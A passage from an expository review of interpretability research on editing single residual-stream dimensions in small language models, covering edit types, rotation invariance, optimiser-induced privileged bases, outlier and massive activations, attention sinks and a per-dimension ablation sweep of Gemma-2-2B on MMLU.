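# Editing single dimensions of small language models: what the causal evidence shows and how reliable it is

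## What a single-dimension edit changes and what it can show

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a score to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. To produce these scores, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which a person running the model on their own computer can read and change mid-computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use such changes as experiments. They alter something inside the model, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. The smallest such experiment alters one number. It is also one of the least computationally demanding, because small language models run on a single graphics card. "Small" here means up to roughly ten billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training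 sets.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that the network carries from layer to layer at each token position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block works on each position separately. Each block computes an update from the vector and adds it back, so the stream serves as what *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the transformer's main communication channel. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns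 the logits into probabilities.

Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). A 20-token prompt produces about 1.2 million residual-stream values (26 × 20 × 2,304, counting the stream once per layer). Editing one dimension at one layer and one token position directly changes one of these values and may change whatever the model computes afterwards.

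A dimension is one numbered entry of the vector, such as entry 334 of 2,304. A direction is a weighted combination of entries, with weights $u$ whose squares sum to 1. The component of the state $h$ along that direction is $h \cdot u = \sum_i h_i u_i$. Dimension 334 is the direction with a 1 in place 334 and zeros elsewhere. A neuron is a hidden unit inside a feed-forward block. It computes one number from the whole vector, multiplies that number by its own list of 2,304 output weights and adds the result to the stream. Switching off a neuron therefore shifts nearly every dimension a little, while zeroing a dimension changes the input of nearly every neuron in the next block.

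### Forms of edit

Write $h_i$ for the value of dimension $i$ at the chosen layer and position. Five edits are in common use.

| Edit | New value | Amount added to $h_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | $h_i \leftarrow 0$ | $-h_i$ |
| Mean | $h_i \leftarrow \mu_i$, the average over a reference set of texts | $\mu_i - h_i$ |
| Overwrite | $h_i \leftarrow c$, a constant or the value from another prompt | $c - h_i$ |
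| Scale | $h_i \leftarrow \alpha h_i$ | $(\alpha - 1)h_i$ |
| Add | $h_i \leftarrow h_i + \delta$ | $\delta$ |

All five add some amount to one entry, and only the last adds the same amount on every prompt. Suppose a dimension sits near 40 on all texts and moves by at most 2 either way. Zeroing it subtracts about 40, which puts the network in a state that may never have occurred in training, and the output can degrade badly for reasons that have little to do with the prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for damage, gives this as the usual objection to zeroing. Setting the dimension to its average changes it by no more than 2, so it tests only whether the model needs the variation, while zeroing also tests whether it needs the constant part. Diego Caples, an interpretability researcher, preferred averages for that reason in a study of code. Every example was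 in Python, so zeroing would have flagged every component the model needs just to recognise Python.

In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024), learned multipliers on whole activation vectors steered simple answers (from Italy to France, for instance) about as well as added vectors, with far fewer learned parameters. On a single dimension, however, a multiplier has almost no effect where the value is near zero, so the size of the edit varies from token to token even when $\alpha$ is fixed.

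The experimenter must also choose a layer, a token position, an edit size and an outcome measure. In Gemma-2-2B, an edit after layer 5 leaves 21 layers that can amplify or cancel it, while an edit after layer 26 is followed only by a final normalisation and the output matrix. Attention runs from earlier tokens to later ones, so an edit at the tenth token cannot affect the first nine. Unless the tenth token is also the last, the edit reaches the next-word prediction only through attention. When the model generates text, the experimenter must decide whether to repeat the edit at each new token. Guda (2026), in *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, switched to repeated edits of a group of directions because later layers had largely repaired a single early edit. The size of an edit, such as adding 10, is hard to interpret without knowing how much the dimension varies on ordinary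 text.

A common outcome measure is the logit difference, the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, use it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \ell(\text{Mary}) - \ell(\text{John}).$$

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends measures such as the logit difference because most effects add up roughly linearly in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. With only two possible tokens, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 raises the first token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while an increase from 5 to 6 raises it only from 0.993 to 0.998. Accuracy is coarser still because it changes only when the answer flips. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking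 for?* (2023) recommends the logit difference over a count of flipped answers for edits to a single direction.

However, the logit difference can also rise just because the wrong name's logit falls. Dahiya and Blondin therefore added a stricter margin, which also requires Mary's logit to rise relative to that of a third name absent from the sentence. One of their interventions raised the ordinary logit difference in all four models they tried, with 95 percent intervals above zero, but on the stricter margin the intervals were above zero in only two models.

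### Three claims and their evidence

Suppose somebody adds 20 to dimension 334, and a model that was about to write "Paris" writes "Rome" instead. People tend to make three claims together about such a result: that the edit changed this output, that dimension 334 represents a nameable concept, such as Italy, and that the finding holds for other prompts and perhaps other models.

With random sampling switched off, the edited and unedited runs differ only in the edit, so the edit caused any difference in this one output. That comparison doesn't show whether an equally large change to a randomly chosen dimension would have done as much. Dahiya and Blondin's results show why this matters, although they replaced whole state vectors at several layers rather than one entry. They used an early training checkpoint of Pythia 160M, an openly released small model. At that stage the model still favours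 the repeated name (average logit difference −0.753). They replaced the state at that name's second mention with the state from a sentence that had a different name there. The average rose to +0.200, but random vectors of the same magnitude raised it to +0.167, so nearly all of the effect came from destroying the old state rather than from the imported name.

An edit that breaks a behaviour tests something different from an edit that produces it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that putting an activation from an intact prompt into a corrupted run shows whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into an intact run shows whether the behaviour depends on the original activation. A dimension can pass one test and fail the other.

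Claiming that a dimension has a meaning requires a prediction that could fail. If dimension 334 stands for Italy, its value should be high on texts about Italy that were not used to find it. Raising it should make the model favour lira over franc as well as Rome over Paris, and should leave arithmetic unchanged. Even a large effect on the output is not enough to show what the dimension means. Dahiya and Blondin found a set of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) whose removal improved the model's answers, but they explicitly declined to conclude from this that the heads copy the repeated name. To test that, they swapped the name at the place the heads read from and left the rest unchanged. The heads' contribution followed the substituted name in all four models.

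Showing that an edit's effect is general requires testing it on prompts that played no part in choosing the dimension, the layer or the size of the edit. Gemma-2-2B has 59,904 combinations of layer and dimension, so the one that scores best on ten prompts will look impressive even if it has no systematic effect. Dahiya and Blondin chose their heads on one set of prompts, then kept that choice fixed and measured the effect on sentences whose names and templates did not appear in the set that supplied the replacement values. They also found the underlying behaviour in all nine of the further training runs they checked, which had different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. A single-dimension result is harder to check in another model, because there is no reason for dimension 334 in one model to correspond to dimension 334 in another.

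### Why a dimension need not mean anything

Nothing in the basic design of a transformer gives entry 334 a role that entry 335 could not play. The argument for this goes through rotation. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation of the vector space, possibly with a reflection, so that $QQ^\top = I$. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate the residual stream of a trained model and leave every output as it was. The steps are short:

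1. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream (the token embeddings and the output matrix of each block) by $Q$. The stream now holds $hQ$ where it held $h$.
2. Multiply every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $Q^\top$. A block that used to receive $hW$ now receives $hQQ^\top W = hW$, the same numbers as before.
3. Check the normalisation in between. RMSNorm divides the vector by its overall size, which a rotation preserves, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(hQ) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\,Q$.

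For example, let the state of a two-dimensional stream be (3, 4), and let a later weight vector (1, 0) read off the first entry, giving 3. A suitable $Q$ turns the state into (4.95, −0.71) and the weight vector into (0.71, 0.71). Their product is still 3, so the model behaves identically, but the first entry of the state is now 4.95, a mixture of both old values.

An edit to dimension 334 in the original model corresponds to a push along a direction involving every dimension of its rotated twin. The two edits have the same effect on the output, so the number 334 has no significance of its own. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this equivalence to rotate large models so that they lose less accuracy when engineers store their numbers at low precision. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) concludes from the same equivalence that there is little reason to expect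 features in the residual stream to line up with single dimensions.

The argument does not apply to neurons, because a feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, between its input and output matrices. Rotating the activations before that function generally gives a different result from rotating them after it. Researchers call a basis privileged when its individual coordinates are special in this way. A feed-forward block has a privileged basis by design, but by the argument so far, the residual stream does not.

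### How far one dimension reaches

If no dimension is special, a feature that the model represents should lie along a direction that has a small component in each of them. In Gemma-2-2B, whose state has 2,304 dimensions, a direction of length 1 that spreads evenly over them has entries of size 1/48, since 2,304 × (1/48)² = 1. Adding $\delta$ to one dimension therefore moves the state by $\delta/48$ along that direction, so the experimenter has to change the dimension by 48 to move the state by 1 along it.

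An edit of 48 is as long as the state itself if the state's entries have a root-mean-square size of 1. It is also at an angle of 88.8 degrees to the intended direction, so nearly all of the movement goes elsewhere. One can choose 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions that are all evenly spread across the dimensions, and changing a single dimension by 48 moves the state by exactly 1, up or down, along every one of them. An edit meant to turn up a feature along one of these directions therefore moves the state just as far along the other 2,303.

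Zeroing has the opposite problem. Suppose the state contains a feature with strength $s$ along a direction spread evenly across all 2,304 dimensions. The feature's component in each dimension has size $s/48$, and zeroing one component lowers the feature's strength by $s/2{,}304$, leaving 99.96 percent of it. We should therefore expect a null result from zeroing one dimension, even if the model relies heavily on the feature.

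Both calculations change if the direction is concentrated in a few dimensions. If its entry in one dimension is 0.5, an edit of 2 to that dimension moves the state by 1 along the direction, and the angle between the edit and the direction is 60 degrees. A strong and specific effect from a small edit is therefore a sign either that something the model uses lies unusually close to that dimension or that later weights on that dimension are unusually large. Whether trained models contain such dimensions is an empirical question.

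### Why the dimensions are not wholly arbitrary

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers reported that certain dimensions of large models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) followed up on this report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using an Anthropic model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. They counted the dimensions that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and found 20 to 60 in a typical layer.

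For a measure without an arbitrary threshold they used kurtosis, which tells how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2\right)^2}.$$

If features point in random directions, the entries of a state should look like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The entries in the trained model had a kurtosis far above 3. The same activations, after a random rotation, came out almost exactly at 3. (A value above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not quite prove that there is none.)

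Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the heavy tails. Standard layer normalisation depends on the coordinates, because it subtracts the average of the entries and multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor, or gain. They trained a model with a single shared gain and no subtraction, and its tails were at least as heavy as before. To test whether rounding error in computer arithmetic was the cause, they rotated that model's weights at random. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 and changed by less than it does between two random seeds. Finally, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In one, all the blocks shared a rotation. The stream then had a kurtosis of 3, while the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates in which the blocks computed. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation, and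 only slight tails remained anywhere. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, so a transformer can do without the large dimensions, at least at this scale.

By elimination, that left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) still describes as the dominant optimiser for language models, keeps for each weight $\theta_i$ a running average $m_i$ of the gradient and another, $v_i$, of its square, and updates

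$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Squaring each coordinate does not commute with rotation, as Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, spells out. The two-dimensional example shows how. For a gradient of (3, 4), Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates, in proportion (1, 1). In the rotated coordinates the gradient is (4.95, −0.71) and the step is (1, −1), which in the old coordinates is (0, 1.41). Gradient descent moves along (3, 4) in either case. Singh's own transformer experiment concerns a similar symmetry inside attention heads, and there Adam drove two equivalent copies of a model apart from the first step.

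Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion about Adam provisional. Caples and Neuhaus tested it directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training under SGD, even though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus call this conclusive. It is strong evidence for a model of that size, but swapping Adam for SGD changes more than the choice of coordinates.

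Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, isolated the coordinates better. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, modifies Adam by rotating each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computing the step in the rotated coordinates and rotating the step back. They compared optimisers on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

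| Optimiser | Gains in the normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | one shared | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (no running average of the gradient itself) | one shared | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer training | one shared | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer training | one shared | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | 3.0 | 26.8 |
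| OrthoAdam | one per dimension | 380.9 | 26.7 |

Comparing OrthoAdam with Adam comes close to isolating the optimiser's effect, and the result supports the optimiser explanation. However, the last row shows that the large values return, even under the rotated optimiser, when each dimension has a separate gain. All six models also used a modified attention function; with the ordinary one, OrthoAdam's kurtosis was 323.0. Elhage and colleagues were therefore right that per-dimension gains are not necessary for the effect, but gains can apparently cause it without Adam's preference for coordinates. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) likewise attributes the most extreme cases to normalisation and per-parameter step sizes acting together. Running Adam in a rotated basis reduced the large values, and so did removing the normalisation layers.

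Gains also limit the rotation argument. In most models, a weight matrix follows each normalisation, and one can fold the gains into that matrix before rotating. But Gemma 2 normalises the output of each block as well as the input, as Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes. The output gains multiply the update just before it joins the stream, and no matrix follows to absorb them. Rotating Gemma-2-2B would take an extra matrix at each of these points, so its dimensions have a slight special status by design, before any training.

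A privileged basis is a statistical property, so it does not show that any single dimension has a meaning. In the model Elhage and colleagues studied, only 1.6 to 4.7 percent of the stream's dimensions stood out, and researchers disagree about whether even these have a function. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are by-products of training that correspond to nothing in the text, since the same ones stand out whatever the input, while *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they help scale the rest of the vector. Heavy tails are not evidence either way about the other 95 percent or more, and an experimenter who picks one of those dimensions should start by assuming the evenly spread case.

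## Unusually large dimensions and the prediction of frequent words

Zeroing one dimension should change little unless it is one of the few with unusually large values. These large dimensions arise during training, mainly because of Adam and the normalisation gains, and researchers have been removing them since at least 2021 to find out what they do. In several current models, the large dimensions of the last layer raise the scores of common words such as "the" as a group, though this finding is easily misread as being about a single dimension.

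### Removing outliers from BERT

BERT is an encoder, a kind of transformer that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. The last normalisation in each layer multiplies each dimension by a gain and adds a learned constant, the bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) counted a dimension as an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, numbers 308 and 381, are outliers. Setting a dimension's gain and bias to zero in all 12 layers changes only 24 weights and makes that dimension zero in every layer's output.

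The intact model had a loss of 2.30 on masked words. Removing the more damaging outlier dimension raised it to 3.33, while removing ordinary dimensions one at a time gave an average of only 2.31. Removing both outliers raised the loss to 4.53, while removing random pairs of ordinary dimensions again gave an average of 2.31. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, removing a single dimension raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23.

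A few large dimensions can also distort measurements by dominating cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two states are. Timkey and van Schijndel showed this in 2021, according to *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026).

### Outliers in the last layer

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of what unusually large dimensions do in newer models, in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. They tested eight next-word models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, only three of which (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) have fewer than ten billion. Each model read the first 100 words of 50,000 101-word passages from Wikipedia, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched the first token of the last word.

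A value counts as extreme if its absolute value is in the top 1 percent of all last-layer values, pooled over all dimensions and passages. An outlier dimension is one whose median value is extreme, so it is extreme on at least half of the passages. By this definition, the models have between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of 3,584 to 5,120.

One ablation sets the outliers to zero and leaves everything else alone. The other keeps only the outliers and sets everything else to zero. After the last layer, the output matrix multiplies these values directly. If $c_i$ is the value of dimension $i$ and $u_{t,i}$ is the matching output weight for token $t$, then

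$$\ell(t) = \sum_i c_i\,u_{t,i}.$$

Zeroing dimension $i$ subtracts exactly $c_i u_{t,i}$ from the logit of each token $t$. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent and the number of different tokens it predicted over the 50,000 passages.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy: intact | Without outliers | Only outliers | Distinct tokens: intact | Without outliers | Only outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
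| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
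| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

As a control, Macocco and colleagues repeated both ablations with the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, using ten random seeds. Removing random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. Keeping only random dimensions left accuracy below 0.1 percent, but the predictions were far more varied than with the outliers alone. Pythia-12B, for example, predicted about 7,254 distinct tokens instead of 195.

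Removing the outliers from the first five models in the table lowers accuracy by 4.7 to 17.7 points and makes the predictions more varied. When only the outliers are kept, Pythia-12B predicts "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages, Llama-3-8B predicts "in" for 15,172 and "and" for 5,227, and OLMo-2-13B predicts "the" for 21,532. Because "the" or "a" is the correct word for 7.5 percent of the passages, a model that predicts only common words can still score a few percent.

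The pattern also appears across the whole vocabulary. Macocco and colleagues regressed how often a model predicts each token on how often the token occurs in the corpus, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope above 1 indicates that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Pythia-12B has a slope of 1.35, which falls to 0.74 without the outlier dimensions. The slope falls in every model except StableLM-2-12B, though only from 1.23 to 1.06 in Mistral-7B and hardly at all in Gemma-2-9B.

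The outliers favour "the" even when the model predicts a rarer word, but the other dimensions outweigh them. Splitting the sum for $\ell(t)$ into an outlier part and a remainder shows this. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", whether or not the prediction is correct, its outliers still add around 5 to the logit of "the", about as much as when it predicts "the" itself. "States" wins because the remaining 5,084 dimensions add even more to the logit of "States". The outliers therefore act much like a constant bonus for common words and don't signal that a common word comes next.

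This finding does not hold for every model. OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B lose almost no accuracy without their outliers, whose contributions to the logits of the favoured tokens sum to nearly zero. When only its outliers are kept, OPT-13B predicts the same token, "I", on 46,181 passages. StableLM-2-12B loses the most accuracy without its outliers, 19.2 points, but its predictions become less varied and its slope rises from 1.27 to 1.72. A large loss of accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence that outliers help predict frequent words. The Gemma result matters for work on small models because the much-studied Gemma-2-2B belongs to the same family.

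The random control is also weaker than it looks, because zeroing the outliers is a far larger edit than zeroing random dimensions. Outlier values lie on average at least eight standard deviations above the mean size of a last-layer value. The control shows that these dimensions matter more than typical ones, but not that an equally large change elsewhere would be harmless. There is better evidence that the outliers help predict frequent words: common words disappear from the model's predictions when the outliers are removed, and the model predicts little else when only the outliers are kept. In earlier work on BERT, however, removing outliers tended to make the model predict common words more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in model type and in the definition of an outlier may explain the conflict.

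### Massive activations and the first token

Even larger values occur in the middle layers, but only at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them massive activations and loosely defined one as a value above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. For a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer meet this definition. The largest is about 2,600, and the median size is 0.2.

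Sun, Chen and colleagues edited these massive values at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. But setting the massive values to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94 percent, so the model's performance depends almost entirely on the constant part of these values rather than on their variation from text to text.

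The constant has to do with attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position up to it, and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to fetch must still put its weight somewhere, and in many heads most of it goes to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the large values help to create one in Llama and Qwen models:

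1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention blocks apply the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. The map steers nearly any token towards a direction that makes an early feed-forward block write huge values. In the seven models they checked, over 98 percent of the vocabulary triggered this when placed first.
2. Normalisation then divides the state by its overall size. Suppose two of 4,096 dimensions hold 2,557 and −1,507 (the averages in LLaMA2-7B) and dominate the length of the vector. RMSNorm turns them into about 55 and −33, while a value of 1 elsewhere becomes 0.02. Whatever the token was, the next block receives nearly the same vector.
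3. The token's key is therefore nearly constant too, and in many heads the queries of ordinary tokens match it better than they match each other's keys.
4. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks write values of opposite sign, which cancel the large ones.

Recent papers disagree about whether the massive values cause the sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats the sinks as a consequence of the massive values. The order in which the two appear is partly consistent with this. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the massive values appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2 and one layer before it in Pythia, but in the same layer in Llama.

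Retraining experiments show that sinks can form without massive values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation. The standard model's largest value was 3,818, and its sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, was 46.0 percent. Also normalising each block's output cut the largest value to 520, but the sink ratio was still 44.7 percent. Replacing normalisation with a function that treats each dimension separately cut the largest value to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0 percent. Neither change made perplexity worse. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the gradients on one path through attention during training also shrinks the massive values, while the sinks persist.

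These results concern models trained to work without large values. An already trained model that relies on them may still collapse when they are removed, as LLaMA2-7B does. However, *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* cites a 2025 finding that suppressing massive activations is harmless in some models. Gemma 2 normalises its block outputs, much like the first retrained variant, so the LLaMA2 result may not apply to it.

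Massive activations also differ from dimensions that are large on most tokens. Using an older definition of such dimensions, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. The two can overlap, as *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports for dimension 1423 of the very large Qwen3-235B. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has learned sinks built into its attention, has no massive activations and still has dimensions that are large on most tokens.

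### Whether any one outlier has the role alone

Macocco and colleagues removed or kept the outliers only as a set. In Pythia-12B, 36 dimensions together add about 5 to the logit of "the", which multiplies its odds by about 150 relative to a token whose logit they don't change. If each contributed equally, it would add 0.14 and multiply the odds by only 1.15. But the contributions may be very uneven, with one dimension supplying most of the increase and others lowering the logit.

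The same study correlated each dimension's value with the corpus frequency of the token the model went on to predict. The results suggest that the outlier dimensions are a mixed group. Their correlations vary widely and include both positive and negative values, whereas those of ordinary dimensions cluster around zero. Many ordinary dimensions still correlate strongly with frequency, so a strong correlation doesn't distinguish the outliers.

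Pythia's training history supports the same conclusion. After 500 steps, the 12-billion-parameter model already predicted "the", "and" and "of" too often, but it had only one outlier dimension, and removing it did not change accuracy. By step 16,000 it had 22 outliers, and removing them lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Only 9 of those 22 are among the 36 outliers in the final model. The model therefore began to overpredict frequent words before most of its outliers appeared, and the set of dimensions that supports this behavior kept changing during training.

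Kovaleva and colleagues tested individual outlier dimensions in a different kind of model, BERT-base. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on standard language tasks and then disabled its two outliers, separately and together. Disabling dimension 308 lowered the score for judging whether two sentences are similar by 23.4 points and the score for judging grammaticality by 2.2. Disabling dimension 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2, so the two dimensions clearly have different functions. On sentiment classification, the separate losses were only 0.6 and 3.4 points, but disabling both dimensions lowered the score by 20.8. Because the combined loss isn't the sum of the separate losses, removing dimensions one at a time can't show how much each contributes to a group's effect.

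The tasks themselves did not require these dimensions either. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.7 to 2.9 points lower, so the remaining dimensions could largely compensate for them.

A claim that a single last-layer dimension favours frequent words would need a separate test that zeroes only that dimension and checks whether the model predicts common words less often and its predictions become more varied. Even a clear result would show only that the dimension consistently makes common words more likely, which is a weaker claim than saying it represents a concept.

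### Why searches by effect size return these dimensions

Suppose an experimenter zeroes every dimension in turn and looks for the largest change in the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". In the last layer, zeroing dimension $i$ changes that difference by

$$-c_i\,(u_{\text{Paris},i} - u_{\text{Rome},i}).$$

The bracket measures how well the dimension distinguishes the two cities, but $c_i$ multiplies it. A dimension with a value of 1 and a weight gap of 0.02 shifts the logit difference by 0.02. One with a value of 20 and a gap of 0.01 shifts it by 0.2, ten times as much, although it distinguishes the cities only half as well. If a dimension has a large value on every prompt, even a small weight gap can produce a large shift, whether the question concerns cities, arithmetic or tone.

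In earlier layers, zeroing a large dimension has a second effect, through normalisation. Suppose a state has 4,096 dimensions, one with a value of 64 and the others with a root-mean-square size of 1. The large one makes up half of the squared length, so RMSNorm shrinks the others by an extra factor of about 1.4. Zeroing it therefore makes every other entry 41 percent larger in the input of the next block.

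*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* gives evidence that models use large dimensions in this way. In a model of 24.6 billion parameters, dimension 304 was large on all tokens, but the gain applied to it after normalisation was as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most other dimensions. This gain removes almost all of the dimension's own value, so its influence must come mainly from rescaling the other dimensions. A standard 2-billion-parameter model failed to train when such values were capped at 100. With learned gates in its attention blocks, the same model trained successfully under a cap of 10, with slightly higher loss. The rescaling is therefore useful, but a model can achieve most of it by other means.

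In BERT, a search for the dimensions with the largest effects would likely return outliers that matter for many tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues tested the model on eight tasks, and on every one, removing either of two outlier dimensions lowered the score more than removing an ordinary dimension, which changed scores by at most 0.4 points on average. Removing dimension 381 did more damage than removing the other outlier on sentiment, grammaticality and duplicate questions, so somebody who had tested only sentiment could easily have called it the sentiment dimension. *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (2025) likewise finds that outlier dimensions contribute significantly more than others to performance on tasks without task-specific training.

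Setting each dimension to its average keeps a dimension from ranking high just because it has a large constant value, as the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B show, but a dimension can still rank high because its values vary widely. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 2,048 token states from each. The dimension with the most variance carried about 9 percent of the total on average (range 1 to 17 percent), and the top five together carried about 19 percent. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an equal share would be 0.024 percent. Replacing the top dimension with its average is therefore still a much bigger edit than doing the same to a typical one, so that dimension will tend to rank high.

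However, variance and size are separate properties. A dimension fixed at 2,000 has no variance, while one that moves between −5 and 5 may have a lot without ever reaching a massive value. A dimension must vary to carry information about the text, and some large dimensions may carry such information. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim interpret certain large dimensions as specific to subject domains. A high rank in a search by effect size doesn't show whether a dimension carries such information or is merely large.

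## Switching off each dimension in turn in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B

If a large dimension carries information about a subject, switching it off should make the model answer fewer questions on that subject correctly. Roh and colleagues tested this by switching off every dimension of a small model, one at a time, and presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2026. This is the most direct test of single dimensions, and at least one of the effects they found is large and also appears on new questions. They have a different and weaker kind of evidence for the meanings they give to particular dimensions.

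### The sweep

The main model is the version of Gemma-2-2B that Google trained to follow instructions. Roh and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They drew 100 questions per subject and split them into an identification set and an evaluation set of 50 each. They then zeroed each of the model's 2,304 dimensions in turn and had it answer all the evaluation questions each time, for a total of about 6.6 million answers (2,304 × 57 × 50).

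The experiment zeroed the dimension at every layer, sparing only the input embeddings. This is a much stronger edit than zeroing it at a single layer, because whatever one layer writes to the dimension is erased before the next layer can read it. The result therefore can't show which layer depends on the dimension.

For each subject, they ranked the dimensions by how much accuracy the model lost when each was switched off, then averaged the losses at each rank over the 57 subjects. The intact Gemma model answers 56.53 percent of the questions correctly. With each subject's top-ranked dimension switched off, it answers about 42 percent correctly. Qwen-3-8B falls much further, from 73.30 to 21.97 percent. The table gives the losses for Gemma. Its last column ranks the dimensions by magnitude instead, which requires no accuracy measurements.

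| Rank | Loss, ranked by damage (points) | The same loss in questions out of 50 | Loss, ranked by magnitude (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.56 | 7.3 | 11.40 |
| 5 | 5.82 | 2.9 | 3.37 |
| 10 | 4.14 | 2.1 | 3.37 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 1.1 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.2 | not given |

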